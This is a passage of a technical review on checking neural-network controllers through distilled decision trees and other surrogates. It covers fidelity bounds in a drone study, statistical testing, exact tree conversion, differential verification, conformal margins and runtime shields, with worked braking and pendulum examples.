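| Keeping the minimum distance throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Finding at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
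| Capturing targets in coordination | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Finding all three targets in time | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The safety figures are close, with gaps of at most 0.6 points. Farooq and Iqbal write that these gaps lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but in their own table every gap is wider than its interval. The gap for collisions is 0.1 points, with an interval of plus or minus 0.09. The gap is about twice the interval for the minimum distance and more than four times the interval for finding all three targets. The verified model and the networks therefore probably differ, though only a little on safety. The comparison also leaves out two of the five safety requirements, those on deadlock and on staying in communication.

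The networks did better than the tree model on all six requirements, probably in part because of the random errors. When Farooq and Iqbal removed these errors, the model's figures for collisions, leaving the area, distance and finding one target moved between a third and two-thirds of the way towards the networks' figures. The model erred on the cautious side here, but the method doesn't guarantee this, and Farooq and Iqbal don't claim that it does. If the limit for finding all three targets had been 46%, the 4.4-point gap on that requirement would have changed the verdict, because the tree model would have failed and the networks would have passed.

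Farooq and Iqbal explain the pattern by noting that most of the disagreements occur in crowded regions, which matter for cooperation, and only 7% occur close to another drone. This is plausible, but the bound is still too loose. Even if only the disagreements at close range could cause a collision, there would be an average of 0.07 × 0.021 × 200 = 0.29 of them per run, which would allow a collision risk of almost 30%. Disagreements far from any other drone can also lead to collisions, by putting two drones on course to meet later.

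The study's stated limits include its use of a grid, which is simpler than real flight, and of a single communication range. Beyond seven or eight drones, the method would need a further layer of simplification. All runs start from random positions, so the figures don't cover drones that start in a cluster or near the edge. Farooq and Iqbal recommend adding a monitor that watches the drones while they fly.

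### Whether several drones need a larger bound

The 2.1% in the drone study is the rate at which one drone's tree disagrees with that drone's network. But the bound relies on the two runs staying identical, and they stop being identical when any of the five drones disagrees. The average number of disagreements per run is therefore five times as high, so the bound is 5 × 4.2 = 21. If the drones' disagreements were independent, at least one drone would disagree in about 10% of steps, which gives almost the same bound.

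No extra factor is needed if ε already counts every step in which any drone disagrees. Tang and colleagues define their errors this way, for the joint action of the whole group. Farooq and Iqbal's formula is correct under that definition, but the 0.021 they put into it is a rate for single drones. This makes no practical difference in their case, because 4.2 and 21 are both above 1 and so place no limit on a probability. In a study with a much smaller ε, omitting the factor could make a failed requirement look like a passed one.

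Good agreement drone by drone may also hide poor agreement as a team. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extended VIPER to several agents and found that trees fitted separately don't reliably capture coordinated behaviour, particularly when the trees are small. Each tree is fitted without regard to what the other trees will do. Their remedy is to grow the trees together and drop training cases in which too few of the agents' trees would predict the right action. (They intend to deploy the trees, so they measure how well the trees perform and not how closely they match the networks.)

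### Testing the network directly is cheaper

Farooq and Iqbal ran a simulation to check the transfer, which also made the transfer unnecessary for the requirements the simulation covered. If the networks have a collision rate of 0.2% over 10,000 runs, they meet the 1% limit in that simulator whatever the trees do.

If the verified risk of 0.3% is exact and the limit is 1%, the bound leaves 0.7 percentage points for disagreement. Over 200 steps, ε can be at most 0.007 ÷ 200 = 0.000035, or one disagreement in about 29,000 decisions. The actual disagreement rate was 600 times as high.

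Engineers can use the rule of three to work out how many tests they need to support such a limit. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if the event hasn't occurred in n trials, they can say with 95% confidence that its probability is at most about 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the exact figures for small samples: 20 trials without a failure support a limit of 13.9%, and 50 support a limit of 5.8%.

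| What the engineers count | What must not occur | Amount needed for the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the network | A collision | About 300 runs |
| Runs in which tree and network are compared | Any disagreement | About 430 runs |
| Independent states in which tree and network are compared | Any disagreement | About 86,000 states |

States from the same run aren't independent, because each resembles the one before it. To get 86,000 independent states, engineers would have to take a single state from each of 86,000 runs. They could instead check every decision in 430 complete runs, but the surrogate and the policy would still have to agree on all 86,000 decisions. At the rate in the drone study, they would disagree on about 1,800. These figures are for one drone. With five drones and a rate measured per drone, the permitted ε falls to 0.000007.

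Direct testing also handles a few bad results better. A network whose true collision rate is 0.2% has only about a 55% chance of completing 300 runs without a collision. To allow for one collision, the engineers need about 475 runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses test runs to certify policies without looking inside them, warns that the number of runs needed rises steeply as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. Its own example uses only 45 runs, all without a failure, to support a 5% limit at 90% confidence.

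Tools for this kind of test already exist. Mazouni and colleagues describe deep statistical model checking, in which a network chooses the actions inside a formal model of its environment, and repeated simulation estimates the probability of an event and the estimate's likely error. This method requires a model of the environment that a computer can run, but so does verifying a tree in PRISM.

Direct testing becomes impractical when failures have to be extremely rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. Showing that a policy collides in no more than one run in a million would take three million runs without a collision. Comparing a tree with the network on sampled runs would take at least three million runs without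 a disagreement, so only a proof that the two agree could do better.

The other weakness is that the result holds only for conditions like those of the test. *Physical AI* makes this point about the rule of three, and adds that trials may be correlated when they share a setup or an operator. The H · ε bound has the same limitation, since ε is also estimated under particular conditions.

### What the tree still adds

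The tree can still be useful, because a model checker can use it to search for a collision among all the starting positions in its model, including rare ones that a few hundred random runs would probably miss. If it finds one, engineers can test the network from the same position. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence about the network.

The disagreements also form a useful list of states to test. In the braking example, a tester who checked the states between 20 and 40 metres at 15 m/s would soon find that the network brakes too late. Reading the tree may also suggest requirements that nobody had thought to write down, whereas direct testing can only estimate how often the network breaks requirements already specified.

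Farooq and Iqbal also used trees because existing tools that build a Markov chain by directly querying a network handle only one agent, while their method can cover several agents that exchange messages. A model that PRISM can recalculate in under an hour is convenient for a team that needs probabilities for 18 requirements under many starting conditions, but it can't replace running the network to confirm the model's answers.

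### If the copy is good enough to approve, why not deploy it?

Rudin argues that no simplified explanation can match its original perfectly. If it did, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time and a user can't tell when, the user can't fully trust either model. Rudin adds that an organisation with a black box and an explanation has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

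If an approved tree differs from the network in ways that matter, the approval doesn't cover the network. If the tree has no such differences, the designers could deploy it instead, and the approval would cover the running system without further argument.

Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on data with meaningful, structured inputs, contrary to the usual reply that the network performs better. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpretable results led to larger gains by exposing errors in the data. A rule list with three rules predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But these are single predictions, and Rudin's evidence doesn't settle whether a small tree can steer a vehicle or coordinate drones as well as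 a network can.

Even where the network is better, the reply undermines the transfer argument. The network can only outperform the tree by acting differently somewhere, so its advantage comes entirely from decisions that the reviewers didn't see in the tree. The H · ε bound limits the difference in every probability, including the probability of success. If H · ε is 0.7%, which the drone example would need, the network's success rate can be at most 0.7 percentage points above the tree's. Designers who could use the bound to approve the network would therefore lose almost nothing by deploying the tree instead.

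A better reply is that the approval covers only a particular property, not overall performance. Reviewers may care only about collisions, while the disagreements affect only fuel use or comfort. The tree could then be a good guide to safety but too clumsy to deploy. This position is coherent, and the network that always brakes at 60 metres shows that a property can carry over despite low fidelity. But the designers can then no longer rely on overall agreement as their evidence. They have to show that the disagreements can't affect the property, because of either their location or their direction.

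Sometimes engineers can't deploy the tree because its inputs, like the ball positions given to the Atari Pong tree, aren't available in service. A vehicle with only a camera would need additional software to supply such numbers. Approval of the tree then depends on the scene having been read correctly, but the network may misread it.

Rudin also points out that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if it published a simple model that did the same job. That explains why companies keep black boxes, but it gives a reviewer no reason to accept one. Another common argument for black boxes is that interpretable models take more effort to build, but that matters little here because the engineers have already built the tree. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require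 organisations to report how well interpretable models do on the same task, so that others can judge whether using the black box is justified.

### A gearbox controlled by the approved table

In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) chose to deploy the copy. They trained networks to select gears in a simulated car with an automatic transmission, using the car's speed, the engine speed and the accelerator pedal's position. By their account, the rules for car software don't permit a neural network in this role, and the international standard, ISO 26262, doesn't provide for machine learning. Automotive engineers already work with look-up tables, so Laflamme and colleagues converted the network into one.

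Laflamme and colleagues sampled the network's choices evenly across all three inputs, with 100 values for each, and fitted decision trees of different depths. The tests in a tree divide each input into ranges, and every combination of ranges becomes one entry in a table. A tree with at most three tests in a row produced a table with 30 entries. They compared this table with the network and an existing controller on a standard American driving cycle. The test allows up to ten speed faults, which occur when the car strays too far from the prescribed speed for more than a second.

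| Controller | Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Table with 30 entries | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing controller | 38.76 | 8 |

The table beats the existing controller but keeps only about a quarter of the network's improvement in fuel economy. Approving and running the same object therefore involves a substantial loss in this case. Designers can reduce the loss by using a larger table, but larger tables take longer to review. Across 34 networks, trees about nine tests deep came close to the fuel economy of their networks. On driving cycles that the networks hadn't trained on, trees six tests deep behaved much like the networks, while trees three tests deep did worse and varied more. All of these results come from simulation, and Laflamme and colleagues leave tests in real vehicles to future work.

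If a manufacturer approved the table and installed the network, the table's record of zero speed faults wouldn't carry over, because the network has eight. Reviewers would also have worried about a problem the network doesn't have. One entry in the table selects fifth gear when the car is going faster than about 40 km/h, the engine is above 3,667 revolutions per minute and the pedal is pressed no more than halfway. The entries next to it at lower engine speeds select eighth. During the test, the small tree briefly shifted down to fifth while the network and the existing controller stayed in eighth.

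Laflamme and colleagues noticed the odd entry by looking at the table. They suggest that engineers change the entry to eighth gear and check whether the result improves. Since the table is the controller, that correction would also change how the car drives.

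## Proving or bounding the gap between copy and network

Laflamme and colleagues avoided the transfer problem by running the table that engineers had inspected. But reviewing one thing and running another can be reasonable. Programmers review source code in a language such as C, then run the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Few ever look at the machine code. They can rely on the source because compilers are meant to preserve behaviour, and some have been proved to do so.

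### Why reviewing source code works

A compiler bug can silently turn a correct program into faulty machine code. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, notes that makers of safety-critical software sometimes turn off all optimisations and review the generated code by hand. Leroy instead offers CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C that comes with a machine-checked proof. CompCert works in 14 passes, and the proofs for each pass combine into a proof for the whole translation.

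The proof concerns observable behaviour, which means the program's sequence of inputs and outputs and whether it finishes, runs forever or performs an undefined operation (such as reading past the end of an array). If the source program can never perform an undefined operation, the machine code does only what the source program allows. Any requirement on observable behaviour proved for the source therefore holds for the machine code too, without further proof.

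In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation instead of proving the compiler correct, since every revision of a compiler would need a new proof. An analyser compares the source program with the generated program and produces either a proof that the generated program correctly implements the source or a counterexample, a scenario in which the two behave differently. A separate checker, simple enough to inspect by eye, then verifies the proof. Leroy points out that a translation checker that has been proved correct gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler.

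A verified compiler reports an error when it can't produce correct code. Distillation has no such check, so VIPER returns a tree however badly it matches the network. The order of work is also reversed, because the tree is made from the network. Programmers who find a fault in source code can correct it and compile again, which changes the program that runs. When reviewers correct a fault in a distilled tree, the network stays as it was.

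No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so a translation checker must sometimes stop without an answer. The comparison is easier for trees in this respect, because a tree and a ReLU network each consist of a finite number of simple pieces, and an algorithm can always determine whether they agree, given enough time. Usually, however, they disagree. For the one-test braking tree, a checker would soon find a counterexample such as 15 m/s at 30 metres, where the tree brakes and the network does not.

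### Exact conversion into a tree

One way to make the tree agree with the network is to calculate it from the network's weights instead of fitting it to examples. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) do this in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* for networks that score each action and choose the highest-scoring one. They propose verifying the tree and running the network, which is legitimate here because the two choose the same action for every possible input.

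Their algorithm builds the tree from the top, using three rules:

1. If a ReLU could be either on or off for the inputs that reach this point, split on whether it is on.
2. Once every ReLU is settled, each score is a plain weighted sum of the inputs. If more than one action could still win, split on which of two scores is higher.
3. If the same action wins for all remaining inputs, make a leaf.

Before each split, the algorithm checks whether any input could actually reach both branches, so it never creates impossible ones. The braking network shows how this works. Its score for carrying on can be the distance d, and its score for braking the sum of its two ReLUs. These switch on at 5 and 15 m/s, so the tree first sorts the states by speed and then compares the scores:

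| Speed v (m/s) | The exact tree brakes when d is at most |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 0 |
| 5 to 15 | 2v − 10 |
| Above 15 | 4v − 40 |

The exact tree has no branch with the first ReLU off and the second on, because no speed produces that combination. A reviewer who compared these formulas with the required v²/10 would find that the vehicle brakes too late at 15 m/s, which the one-test tree hid. The exact tree also matches the network at speeds outside the data, and both give 80 metres at 30 m/s.

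Chang and colleagues call the result a soft decision tree because each test passes a weighted sum through a smooth function. They then compare the output with a fixed threshold, so every test still has a definite answer. The tests are slanted, unlike those in CART trees.

They tried the method on cart-pole and on mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill. Converting each network took less than a minute. When the reachable states were calculated a step or two at a time, verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network in mountain car and up to twice as fast in cart-pole. When the solver had to consider a whole mountain car run at once, it exceeded 60,000 seconds for runs longer than 38 steps with the network and 64 steps with the tree. That network had a single hidden neuron, and its tree had three leaves.

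Larger networks lead to much larger trees. Chang and colleagues prove that the size of the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the network's layers, but the exponent includes the number of inputs. For four inputs and two hidden layers of 256 neurons, their formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ nodes, which must still be multiplied by a factor for the number of actions. This is an upper limit, and the actual tree may be far smaller. But each test may combine all four inputs, so even a few hundred tests would be hard to interpret.

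For all but very small networks, the exact tree is convenient for a solver, but a person cannot review it, so reviewers would read the requirements and the solver's verdicts instead. The proof of equivalence also treats inputs and weights as exact real numbers, while a computer rounds them, so near a boundary the running network could still output a different action from the tree's. CompCert has similar gaps, as Leroy lists the parser at the start and the assembler and linker at the end as unverified.

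### Proving that two models agree

Engineers who already have two models can try to prove that they agree. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, study this for pairs of neural networks, typically a tested network and a smaller version made by removing some of its parts. They use two definitions of equivalence, both of which apply to every input in a stated region:

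- **Equivalence within a tolerance.** The outputs of the two networks differ by less than a fixed amount ε. (This ε is a difference between outputs, unlike the disagreement rate in the H · ε bound.)
- **Equivalence of the top choice.** The same action has the highest score in both networks.

A tolerance is useful when the output is a quantity. If two controllers' braking distances always differ by less than half a metre, and the approved one always stops with at least half a metre to spare, the other also stops in time. A tolerance may not be enough when the output is a choice between actions. If one network scores braking at 0.51 and carrying on at 0.49, and the other scores them at 0.49 and 0.51, their scores agree to within 0.03 but they choose different actions.

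Proving either kind of equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete. A single input on which two networks differ shows that they are not equivalent, and anyone can check it by running both. Proving that no such input exists may require checking exponentially many ReLU patterns, as verifying a single network can. No fast method is known, and finding one would also give fast methods for every other problem in coNP. In the worst case, proving equivalence is therefore no easier than verifying the network directly.

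Practical cases can be much easier, especially when the two networks have similar weights. Suppose engineers retrain the braking network and both of its slopes change from 2 to 2.01. Up to 20 m/s, the original's braking distance lies between 0 and 40 metres and the new one's between 0 and 40.4. From these ranges alone, a checker could conclude only that they differ by at most 40.4 metres. Differential verification follows the difference itself through the layers. If a neuron has weight w₁ and constant b₁ in one network and w₂ and b₂ in the other, and receives inputs x and y, then

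(w₁x + b₁) − (w₂y + b₂) = w₁(x − y) + (w₁ − w₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term is the difference so far, multiplied by the weight, and the other terms are the difference this layer adds. Both braking networks receive the same speed, so x − y starts at zero and the new difference is −0.01v, which is at most 0.2 metres in size. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the difference is still at most 0.2 metres after the ReLU. The second unit adds at most another 0.2 metres, so the two braking distances differ by at most 0.4 metres.

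Teuber and colleagues built a tool, VeryDiff, that does this for whole regions of inputs. Across a region, each ReLU in a matching pair may be always off, always on, or on for some inputs and off for others, which gives nine combinations. In three of them, the difference has no simple linear form, so VeryDiff uses a range certain to contain it. If the final range is too wide, the tool halves the region and tries again.

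On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, VeryDiff proved equivalence within a tolerance in 150 cases, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN and 110 for Marabou, both general verifiers. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved it in 352 cases, α,β-CROWN in 175 and Marabou in 10. However, α,β-CROWN was better at finding disagreements in the digit networks, with 110 against VeryDiff's 62.

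Tracking the difference between the two networks did not help prove that they make the same top choice, and it slowed the proofs down. If two actions have nearly equal scores, a small permitted difference can swap their order, so even a tight bound does not prove that the networks choose the same action. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement, that the second network must choose the same answer wherever the first is, for example, at least 90% confident. On networks that classify particles at CERN, VeryDiff proved this kind of equivalence in 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN.

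This compromise suits cases where people already trust a network and want to run a smaller version of it. With a distilled tree, reviewers trust the tree and have reason to doubt the network, including its confidence. Using that confidence to decide where agreement matters would exclude the states where the network is unsure, which may be where a reviewer most needs to know what it does.

### When one of the models is a tree

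A verifier can compare a tree with a network one leaf at a time. Each leaf covers a box of states and assigns them all the same action, so the verifier searches the box for a state in which the network chooses a different one. A tree with 100 leaves requires 100 searches, each an ordinary verification problem for the network. The verifier can't subtract weights, because a tree has no layers to match with the network's. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, also go through boxes one by one to check requirements on combinations of up to 25 trees.

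The one-test braking tree has four boxes once distance is included:

| Box, for speeds up to 20 m/s | Tree's action | Does the network always agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m/s, distance up to 10 m | Brake | No, at 5 m/s and 5 m it carries on |
| Up to 10 m/s, distance above 10 m | Carry on | Yes |
| Above 10 m/s, distance up to 40 m | Brake | No, at 15 m/s and 30 m it carries on |
| Above 10 m/s, distance above 40 m | Carry on | Yes |

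The two models aren't equivalent, but the box-by-box check shows that they disagree in only one direction, since the network carries on wherever the tree does. If the tree meets a requirement such as "never brake more than 40 metres from the obstacle", the network therefore meets it too. The same doesn't hold for the requirement to brake in time, which needs the two models to agree in the boxes where the tree brakes.

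The models also don't need to agree everywhere. Suppose a verifier has calculated a set of states that the tree can never leave from any permitted start, whatever the chance events. If the network matches the tree throughout that set, it can't leave the set either, so every property of the tree's runs also holds for the network's. Checking agreement only within the set is a smaller task, but a single disagreement there breaks the argument.

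### Copies that allow more than the network does

A safety argument doesn't require the copy to match the network exactly. It can use an abstraction, which is a simplified model that allows everything the original can do and possibly more. If nothing the abstraction allows leads to a collision, the original can't cause one. A collision in the abstraction doesn't prove that the original can cause one, because it may come from behavior that only the abstraction allows.

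Suppose the engineers correct the braking network so that it brakes five metres earlier at every speed. It now meets the requirement with at least 2.5 metres to spare. They divide the speeds from 0 to 20 m/s into bands 1 m/s wide and describe what the network can do in each. Between 15 and 16 m/s, the distance at which it starts braking rises from 25 to 29 metres. In that band, the copy must brake within 25 metres, must not brake beyond 29, and may do either in between.

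To check the copy, a verifier compares the latest braking it allows in each band with the distance required at the band's highest speed. Nineteen bands pass. The band from 15 to 16 m/s fails, because the copy may wait until 25 metres and a vehicle at 16 m/s needs 25.6. This is a false alarm, since the real network brakes at 29 metres at that speed. Splitting the band in half removes it:

| Speed band (m/s) | Latest braking the copy allows (m) | Required at the top of the band (m) |
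|---|---|---|
| 15 to 16 | 25 | 25.6 |
| 15 to 15.5 | 25 | 24.0 |
| 15.5 to 16 | 27 | 25.6 |

The copy now has 21 bands, is easy to read and proves that the network brakes in time up to 20 m/s. It often does not specify a single action, so it has no fidelity in the usual sense. But it is much more useful for an approval than the 16-leaf tree that matched the original network in 99.5% of tested states.

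Building such a copy requires guaranteed bounds on the network's output within each region. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calculates the range of the network's output over a region. If that range doesn't determine whether the network chooses a given action, the procedure splits the region and repeats the calculation. It stops when the answer is the same throughout each part or the parts reach a minimum size. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this to networks that choose actions probabilistically. Each region of its abstraction has a lower and an upper limit on the probability of every action, and the real policy's probabilities always stay within these limits.

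The environment can be simplified in the same way. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) replace complicated equations of motion with a small ReLU network plus a disturbance. They prove a limit on the network's error and let the disturbance take any value up to that limit. If no run of the simplified system reaches an undesirable state, no run of the original system does either.

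*Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (2023) comes closer to the compiler. It starts with a verified controller stored as a very large table and trains a small network to reproduce it. Because the table is finite, the method can check the network against every entry. It stores the entries the network gets wrong in a second, much smaller table, which overrides the network when the controller runs, so the proof holds despite the network's errors. Engineers could in principle add a list of exceptions to a distilled tree, but they can't check every case when the states are continuous, and a long list would make the copy hard to read.

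Mazouni and colleagues review an abstraction method that groups states by a set of conditions and checks the network's behaviour in each group. It needs full access to the network, a formal model of the problem and conditions chosen by hand. The number of regions in an abstraction also multiplies with each extra input, as the number of steps in a tree does, unless the procedure can leave most of them undivided.

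Farooq and Iqbal consider a partial version for their drones. Their model of the trees includes random errors but can still be more favourable than the networks. They suggest replacing each estimated probability with a 99% confidence interval and calculating the worst case within the intervals. They estimate that this would raise the verified collision risk from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still under the 1% limit, and take two to three times as long. But the intervals would come from simulated runs, so they would account for sampling variation but not for a change in conditions.

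### Measuring the gap on sampled runs

When the network is too large or its inputs too complex for any of these proofs, engineers can measure how far its runs differ from the surrogate's and add a safety margin. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) do this in *Bridging Dimensions* for networks that control simulated systems from camera images. Their surrogates are smaller networks that receive a few numbers, such as an angle and a speed. A verifier can handle these smaller networks, though they are no easier for a person to read. The same argument would apply if the surrogate were a tree.

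The method has five steps:

1. Train one or more small controllers to imitate the image-based network, while limiting how sharply their output can change.
2. For each small controller, calculate a region that is certain to contain all its runs from a given set of starting states.
3. Run the small controller and the image-based network from the same randomly chosen starts, and record the greatest distance between the two runs in each pair.
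4. Choose a distance that covers most of these pairs, and widen the region from step 2 by that amount on every side.
5. Check whether the widened region meets the requirement. Where it doesn't but simulated runs of the image-based network succeed, retrain the small controllers or divide the starting states more finely, and try again.

Step 4 uses conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a limit on the next one. Given k recorded distances and an allowed failure probability α, the method sorts the distances from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Geng and colleagues use 60 pairs of runs for each group of starting states and set α to 5%. Since 61 × 0.95 = 57.95, the limit is the 58th smallest distance. The distance for a new pair drawn in the same way is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it exceeds the limit at most 5% of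 the time, whatever the distribution of the distances.

In the braking example, a verifier might prove that the surrogate always stops at least three metres from the obstacle. If the 58th smallest distance between paired runs is two metres, the network will stop at least one metre away in at least 95% of approaches. The H · ε bound allows for a new disagreement at every decision, but each distance here covers a whole run, so it does not need to be multiplied by H. Small differences in action that barely move the vehicle also add little to the distance.

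Geng and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum, mountain car and cart-pole. They divided the starting states into small cells and simulated ten runs from each to determine which cells were safe. Coverage is the share of safe cells that the method verified, and precision is the share of verified cells that were safe. For comparison, they applied conformal prediction to the image-based network without a surrogate.

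| Task | Coverage, direct | Coverage, with surrogates | Precision, direct | Precision, with surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 99.98% | 99.85% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 100% | 100% |

With the same data, the method verified between 7 and 25 percentage points more of the safe cells when it used surrogates. This is the best evidence so far that a surrogate can add something to direct testing. A likely reason is that the proof about the small controller covers the differences between starting states, so sampling only has to account for the gap between the two controllers. In mountain car, however, the error rate was slightly higher with surrogates, and about one in fifty verified cells was actually unsafe.

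Several small surrogate controllers worked better than one. In the pendulum task, coverage was 46.6% with one and 79.4% with four. Geng and colleagues also tried measuring how much the controllers' actions differed, then widening the range of possible actions at every step. This method was more cautious, with coverage of 40.5% for the pendulum and 26.6% for mountain car, because the extra uncertainty builds up over the run.

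They also added random errors to the link between the true state and the image. With the larger errors, coverage for the pendulum fell from 79.4% to 52.7%, but every verified cell was still safe. The poorer match between the two controllers widened the margin, so the method approved fewer cells, as it should.

### What the 95% refers to

The conformal argument of Geng and colleagues shows that the network's run from a new starting state drawn at random will stay within the widened region with a probability of at least 95%. Their theorem is worded more strongly, as if the region had a 95% chance of containing every run from the starting set. Under the weaker guarantee, up to one start in twenty may lead outside, and those starts could all lie close together. An approval that requires a collision risk below 1% needs a smaller α. With α at 1%, the method requires at least 99 pairs of runs for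 each group, and with α at one in a million it requires at least 999,999. Conformal prediction is therefore no better suited to very rare failures than direct testing.

The 95% also depends on the new start coming from the same distribution as the measured ones. Geng and colleagues made that distribution uniform within each group, and they name their reliance on a fixed distribution as a limitation compared with a full proof. A vehicle that starts most of its approaches from one difficult part of the tested range could fail far more than 5% of the time.

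Several later methods address parts of this problem. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) adds a confidence level to account for the possibility that the measured runs were unrepresentative by chance. It also states that the guarantee applies only to the starting distribution and the policy that produced the data. A different controller produces a different distribution of runs, so a margin measured only on the approved tree's runs doesn't cover the network.

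*PCA-DDReach* (2025) describes a method that trains a surrogate on simulated runs and uses a more cautious form of conformal prediction to allow for differences between the simulator and the real system. Engineers still have to assume a limit on the size of those differences. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) sets a separate margin for each time step and each state variable, so a large error late in the run doesn't have to widen the region at the start. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) reports that, for a network with 60 hidden layers, a surrogate gave a tighter region than direct sampling did, with the same guarantee. This result agrees with the coverage results of Geng and colleagues.

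### Verifying the network itself

If a tool can verify the deployed network directly, there is no need to transfer results from a copy. Tools such as α,β-CROWN compute bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs, and *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) proposes using them to check safety requirements when the environment is known only from data. Whole runs are harder to verify. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), methods that follow a network and its environment from step to step are limited to controllers with hundreds of neurons, because the computed regions become too wide for larger ones. Hundreds of neurons are enough for many controllers that work from a few sensor readings, and engineers should try direct verification before they distil a network in order to verify it.

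Camera images cause a separate difficulty. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that tools for analyzing whole runs take a short list of state variables as input, and no formula gives the image a camera will produce in a given state. Some researchers therefore keep the controller and replace the camera with a surrogate, a model that generates an image from the state.

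*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses such a model for emergency braking. With greyscale images, the method reached a verdict for every group of starting states, including the 38% that the best earlier verifier had left undecided. With colour images, it reached a verdict for over 80% of the state space. The guarantees apply to the system with the artificial camera, and no proof connects that camera with the real one. The colour results also apply only to a version of the network whose final part is convolutional. The released version uses attention there and remains unverified.

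## Letting the approved copy overrule the network

Engineers use the proofs and bounds described so far to show, before a network goes into service, that it will behave like something reviewers have approved. They can instead leave the network unproved and let the approved program replace the network's actions while the system runs. The approval then applies to the combined system of the network, the program and the rule for switching between them. This system can meet a requirement even if the program and the network rarely agree.

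If the vehicle's computer follows the tree whenever the tree's action differs from the network's, the vehicle always does what the tree would do, and the engineers could remove the network without changing the vehicle's behavior. To benefit from the network, they have to let it depart from the approved tree in some states and show that those departures are harmless.

### A shield for the braking vehicle

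The usual solution is to define a safe region, a set of states that the approved program never leaves once the system is inside it. For the braking vehicle, the program can be as simple as "brake at every decision", and the region can be all states in which the distance d is at least v²/10. Both fit into one number:

E = v²/10 − d.

E is zero or less inside the region and above zero in a collision, when d is zero but v is still positive. While the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², the stopping distance v²/10 and the distance to the obstacle shrink at the same rate, so E stays constant. A vehicle that brakes from inside the region therefore stays inside it.

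At each decision, the shield predicts where the vehicle will be a tenth of a second later if it follows the network. If that state is still in the region, the vehicle takes the network's action. Otherwise it brakes. Either way, it is in the region at the next decision, where the same argument applies again. The argument holds even if the network chooses its actions at random.

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and is 23 metres from the obstacle. The original two-unit network does not brake, because at this speed it brakes only within 20 metres. Another tenth of a second at this speed would bring the vehicle to 21.5 metres, less than the required 22.5, so the shield brakes. The network would not brake at the next decision either, and the shield brakes again. Stopping from 15 m/s takes 30 braking decisions, and the shield makes all of them.

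"Always brake" is useless as a description of the network. Its fidelity is 12.5% on the test range out to 100 metres, because it matches the network only where the network brakes. But when used as a shield, it makes a controller that would hit the obstacle at 5 m/s stop in time.

### A program and a region for the pendulum

For most systems, nobody can write down the safe region by hand. Zhu and colleagues, who extracted the one-line pendulum program, search for the program and the region together. Their pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright and must stay within 90 degrees. The method works like this:

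1. Choose a form for the program. For the pendulum, the force is one number times the angle plus another number times the angular velocity, and both numbers start at zero.
2. Change the two numbers slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and simulate the pendulum with each version. Score each version by how closely its forces match the network's in the states it visits, with a large penalty for unsafe states. Adjust the numbers towards the better version and repeat until they settle. The result is −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity.
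3. Use a solver to find a formula E that is zero or less in every starting state, above zero in every unsafe state, and never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control. The states where E is zero or less form the safe region.
4. If the solver finds no such formula, repeat the search with a smaller set of starting states. Then build further programs, each with its own region, until the regions cover all the starting states.
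5. In service, predict the next state under the network's action. If it lies in the region, use that action. If not, use the program's.

Step 2 resembles DAgger, since the program is in control while the network supplies the answers. Zhu and colleagues also tried to train a linear program directly by reinforcement learning for a pendulum with limited force, but failed despite many attempts. With the network as a guide, they quickly found a suitable program.

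Step 5 is included because, in the paper's words, a safety proof of the program "does not automatically lift" to the network. On the original pendulum, the shield never had to act. The researchers then tightened the limit from 90 degrees to 30, as a Segway-type vehicle would require, and built a new shield. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 decisions each, the pendulum entered the unsafe states 41 times under the network alone. The shield prevented all 41 failures by replacing 414 of the five million decisions.

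### How often the program steps in

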